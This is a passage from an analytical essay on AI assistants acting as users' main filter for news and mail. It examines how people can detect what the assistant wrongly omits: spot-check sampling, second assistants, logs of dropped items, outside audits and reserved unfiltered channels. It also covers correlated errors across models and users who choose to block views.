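These concerns justify making exports easier to edit, but not forbidding them, because a provider that may withhold memories for privacy reasons can use privacy as an excuse to make leaving harder. An export could give the date and origin of each entry, so that "not interested in local politics" would appear beside the three skipped stories that produced it. The user could then delete that entry and keep the one about her father's heart disease, or leave out everything medical. Editing would take her perhaps an hour, adding back some of the work that the export was supposed to save.

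## When no unfiltered channel is left

A person whose assistant leaves out a council scandal can still hear about it from a neighbor, a headline in a shop or another assistant. Full filtering would close most of these routes, because one assistant would handle nearly all outside news. Nobody lives like this yet. *AI's got news for you*, from the British think tank IPPR, reports that 24 percent of people use AI to look for information each week. But some technologists expect full filtering. The security writer Daniel Miessler predicts that people's assistants will become their "primary filter for reality", deciding what they watch, what they read and which events stand out.

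### Is full filtering different in kind?

The argument that it is different runs as follows:

1. People discover a source's mistakes mainly by comparing it with other sources.
2. Under full filtering, the other sources reach them through the same assistant.
3. Whatever made the assistant drop or distort a story will usually affect its handling of other reports of that story too.
4. The assistant's mistakes therefore lose their ordinary check.

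Losing every unfiltered channel affects how people correct mistakes, but not necessarily how many mistakes there are. A fully filtered person could easily be better informed than someone who skims 200 items alone. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a test by the law firm Redgrave in which an AI tool found 88 percent of the relevant documents in a collection of 45,004, while a 24-person team using older software found 64 percent. But Redgrave could measure the team's misses only because an expert separately reviewed a random sample of the whole collection, and a fully filtered user has no such expert.

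Losing the last unfiltered channel seems to be a change of degree rather than kind. Suppose the assistant drops a story, and each outside contact the user has that week, such as a chat or a radio bulletin, has a 5 percent chance of mentioning it. With 40 contacts, the user has an 87 percent chance of hearing the story anyway. With ten the chance is 40 percent, with two it is 10 percent, and with none it is zero. There is no sudden drop at the end, but the last few contacts matter most because each lost contact lowers the chance more when fewer remain. If only one contact in 1,000 would mention the story, as with a change to a planning rule, even 40 contacts give a 4 percent chance. For obscure matters, heavy users of assistants may already be close to full filtering.

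A user who hears from a friend about a story the assistant dropped also learns that the assistant drops such stories, and can start checking it. A user with no outside contact loses this evidence completely and can judge the assistant's reliability only from its own output.

### Checks that survive

Conversation is probably the best remaining check, at least for events that people talk about. Miessler expects assistants to monitor and summarize even face-to-face meetings, which would weaken this check. Still, people can compare a summary of a conversation with their own memory of it, which they can't do with an article they never saw.

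Direct experience corrects some mistakes, but often late. A resident who never read about the hospital's night closure will find out when they reach a locked door. This check weakens if the assistant simply directs the resident to the other hospital, since they may never learn of the closure. Lukas Finnveden makes a broader version of this point in Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024). Until now, people and groups have partly depended on accurate beliefs to gain influence. If they hand all their decisions to AI, their own beliefs could become much less accurate without reducing their influence. Finnveden isn't sure how much that incentive mattered in the past.

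A partner's assistant can help if it comes from a different company. When Yang compared the news outlets cited by AI search models, models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, while models from different companies scored between 0.11 and 0.58.

Auditors can find gaps that no user would notice. For *Revealed* (2026), IPPR put 100 news queries to four AI tools and found that ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, Britain's most popular and trusted news outlet. The BBC had tried to block AI companies from using its content, so the omission may not reflect bias by the providers. Under full filtering, users would hear of an audit only if their assistant passed on criticism of its own provider, but the audit could still help them if it led the provider or a regulator to act. IPPR switched off personalization for its test, however, so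 it couldn't detect what an assistant leaves out for a particular person.

The second premise is therefore too strong for matters that people discuss with each other or encounter directly. It holds best for an email sent to one person, or for a distant event that none of that person's friends follow.

### What a spot check can find

A user could also check the assistant by reading some raw items at random. If the assistant wrongly hides a share p of all items, the chance that a random sample of n items contains at least one of them is:

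1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 2 percent, the user must read 149 items, or about five a day for a month, to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that was wrongly hidden. If none of the 149 was wrongly hidden, the true rate is probably below 2 percent, but it may not be zero. For someone whose assistant collects 180 items a day, even a 2 percent rate means more than 100 wrongly hidden items a month.

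The formula assumes that the user recognizes a wrongly hidden item on seeing it. If they recognize only half, the effective rate is p ÷ 2, and the sample has to be about twice as large:

| Share wrongly hidden | Items needed if the user recognizes all of them | Items needed if the user recognizes half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Half is a reasonable guess. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, cite their earlier finding that human reviewers of legal documents caught 59 percent of the relevant ones on average. People also overestimate how much their own searches find. In a 1985 experiment, lawyers and paralegals searched files about a train accident until they believed they had at least 75 percent of the relevant documents, but they had only 20 percent. In a later study, most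 participants thought they had found 51 to 60 percent, when the average was 7 percent.

Users may find it even harder to recognize important news, because an item's importance can depend on other items they haven't seen. A notice about a building contract looks dull to someone who doesn't know that the contract went to the council leader's relative. Knowing that the assistant rejected an item may also prejudice the user against it, so a fair test would mix rejected and accepted items without labels.

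The sample also has to come from the raw material, not just from what the filter discarded. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* explains how the older software in Redgrave's test reported that the review had found 100 percent of the relevant documents, while the expert's sample put the figure at 64 percent. The software had sampled only the documents that its algorithm had discarded, none of which was relevant. The missing documents were ones that human reviewers had read and wrongly marked as irrelevant.

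A morning brief can lose information in a similar way. The assistant used the teacher's email but left out the remark about an unhappy child, so the remark isn't in the discard folder. The user should therefore sample from everything that arrived and compare it with the brief. This is easy for email because the mailbox holds the originals, but nobody has a complete list of the web articles an assistant could have found. If half of the wrongly hidden items never enter the pool being sampled, no sample will reveal them, and the user will underestimate how much the assistant wrongly hides.

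Even an original article may not be free of AI. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that 1.1 to 7.6 percent of the citations in answers from four AI search tools led to AI-generated sources, depending on the tool and topic.

### Choosing to be closed off

Some people may not want these checks. Finnveden expects some to ask their assistants to keep them from being persuaded of views they now find reprehensible but that may be correct, which could stop them from ever changing their minds. Communities might also press members to use filters with this effect, even if that isn't the stated aim. The damage might not correct itself, because people with poor judgment may prefer to keep their mistaken views. Finnveden thinks this risk is greatest in fields such as ethics, which have few objective standards. Someone who in 1950 had permanently blocked every argument for legalizing homosexuality would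 have kept a view that many of their neighbors later abandoned.

But people also have a right to withhold their attention. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders stop a company from mailing them advertisements they considered sexually provocative, without any official judging whether they were right. Many refusals are reasonable. A bereaved parent may want no more stories about car crashes, and a member of a minority may be tired of arguments about whether they deserve equal rights.

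Refusing to hear from a sender is different from refusing to hear a conclusion from anyone. Someone who cancels a newspaper still sees headlines and talks to people who read it. An AI assistant can recognize an unwelcome argument in any wording and remove it, even from a friend's letter. Older ways of refusing information let some of it through, so they are poor guides to what this kind of filtering would do.

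For adults who choose freely, the right to refuse still seems stronger, because otherwise a provider or a government would decide which arguments people must hear. The assistant can respect a user's current choice and still protect later ones. It could let each block expire after a year unless the user renews it, and report how many items it withheld. Many people would renew every time, but they would have to make that decision each year.

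Community pressure weakens the case for obeying the filter, since the choice may not be the member's own. Private settings would help by letting a member loosen the filter without anyone knowing, but not if the community supplies and controls the assistant.

### When many people share one mistake

Imagine two countries where every reader misses 1 percent of the important stories. In the first, readers use thousands of filters that make independent mistakes, so about 1 percent of readers miss any given story and the other 99 percent can tell them about it. In the second, everyone relies on one model, so they all miss the same stories and nobody can tell the others what they missed.

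The assistants of 2026 fall somewhere between the two. Their sources differ a great deal. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) recorded 528 web pages cited by ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity on one day in June, 509 of them by only one of the four. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, found that AI overviews on Baidu and Google drew on 3,183 websites for the same Chinese queries but shared only 103.

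Answers that cite different sources can still be similar, however. Li and colleagues scored how similar the overviews were in meaning across three settings, including Google in English, and typical scores were 0.70 to 0.81 out of 1. Answers to the same question will always look somewhat alike on such a measure. *Ask Again* (2026) offers a sharper comparison by repeatedly asking the same engine identical questions. Pairs of ChatGPT's lists scored 0.82 for similarity when they cited the same websites and 0.77 when they cited different ones. Asking again is therefore a weak check, even when the second answer cites new sources.

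Many systems also share some sources. Wikipedia was the most cited website in all three search systems that *Answer Bubbles* examined, so an error there could reach the users of all three. The Guardian was the top source for both ChatGPT and Gemini in IPPR's test. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* that each tool gave an average of 34 percent of its news citations to a single outlet. Nielsen (2026) calculated in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access* that this is far more concentrated than British people's use of news through search, social media or print in 2017. Nielsen notes that the older figures mostly come from tracking real readers and the new ones from test prompts, so the comparison is rough.

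Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Suzgun and colleagues found that all four companies' chatbots repeatedly gave similar wrong answers to news questions in Hindi. One question was about India's share of the world's merchant sailors, which the BBC's Hindi article put at 7 percent and English sources put at 10 to 12 percent.

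*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that forecasting errors by older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Some correlation is unavoidable, since two careful forecasters who both give a coin toss 50 percent will make identical errors. Spiro found no clear sign that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters, but the study had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

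In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) challenge the idea that models agree too much. They reanalyzed data like Kim's, accounting for differences in question difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. They also warn that if all the models share a blind spot, this method will attribute the resulting errors to question difficulty.

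Someone who uses a second assistant to check the first will still miss a village council's decision if both assistants miss it. The result is the same whether the decision was hard to find or the two models had learned the same bias.

### Four ways to check for omissions

| Check | What it catches best | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second assistant from another provider | Stories that one provider's search or ranking drops | Whatever both assistants drop | A second company reads the user's mail |
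| A log of dropped items | Discarded mail and patterns in what the assistant discards | Articles it never found, and points lost in summaries | Storage, and someone or something to search it |
| Outside audits | Faults that affect many users | Omissions specific to one person | Little for the user |
| A reserved unfiltered channel | Prominent news, and mail from chosen senders | Obscure news and unexpected senders | A few minutes a day |

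A second assistant works best if its weaknesses differ from the first one's, and audits can help users choose. IPPR's results suggest that ChatGPT and Gemini were a poor pair for anyone who wanted BBC reporting, while Perplexity cited the BBC for 36 percent of queries. Such advice dates quickly because the tools' sources "can change overnight", according to IPPR, quoted by Tobitt. *NewsBench* (2026) tested four assistants on 3,135 prompts and found that none was best overall. ChatGPT's answers passed the factual check 91.1 percent of the time, compared with 58.9 percent for Claude's, but Claude used better sources.

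A log is more useful when an independent source can confirm that it is complete. If the mail service delivered 80 emails, the log should account for all 80. The second assistant could then search the first one's log for mistakes, which is less work for the user than comparing two briefs.

The reserved channel can be an edited one. A radio bulletin leaves out most of the day's news, but its omissions have different causes from the assistant's. Ordinary search results can also provide a second view. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* found that, of the sources appearing in either Google's AI Overviews or its ordinary results, only 18 percent appeared in both. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found overlaps of 4 to 15 percent between AI tools' sources and Google's top ten for consumer rankings. Unlike a bulletin, though, a search requires the user to suspect that something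 is missing.

For personal mail, the user could name senders whose messages always arrive in full, such as the clinic, the court, the landlord and the school. This is probably the best protection against the most harmful omissions, because it doesn't depend on the assistant's judgment. The user still has to read those messages, and the habit can fade, as Siegler's habit of reading the inbox did.
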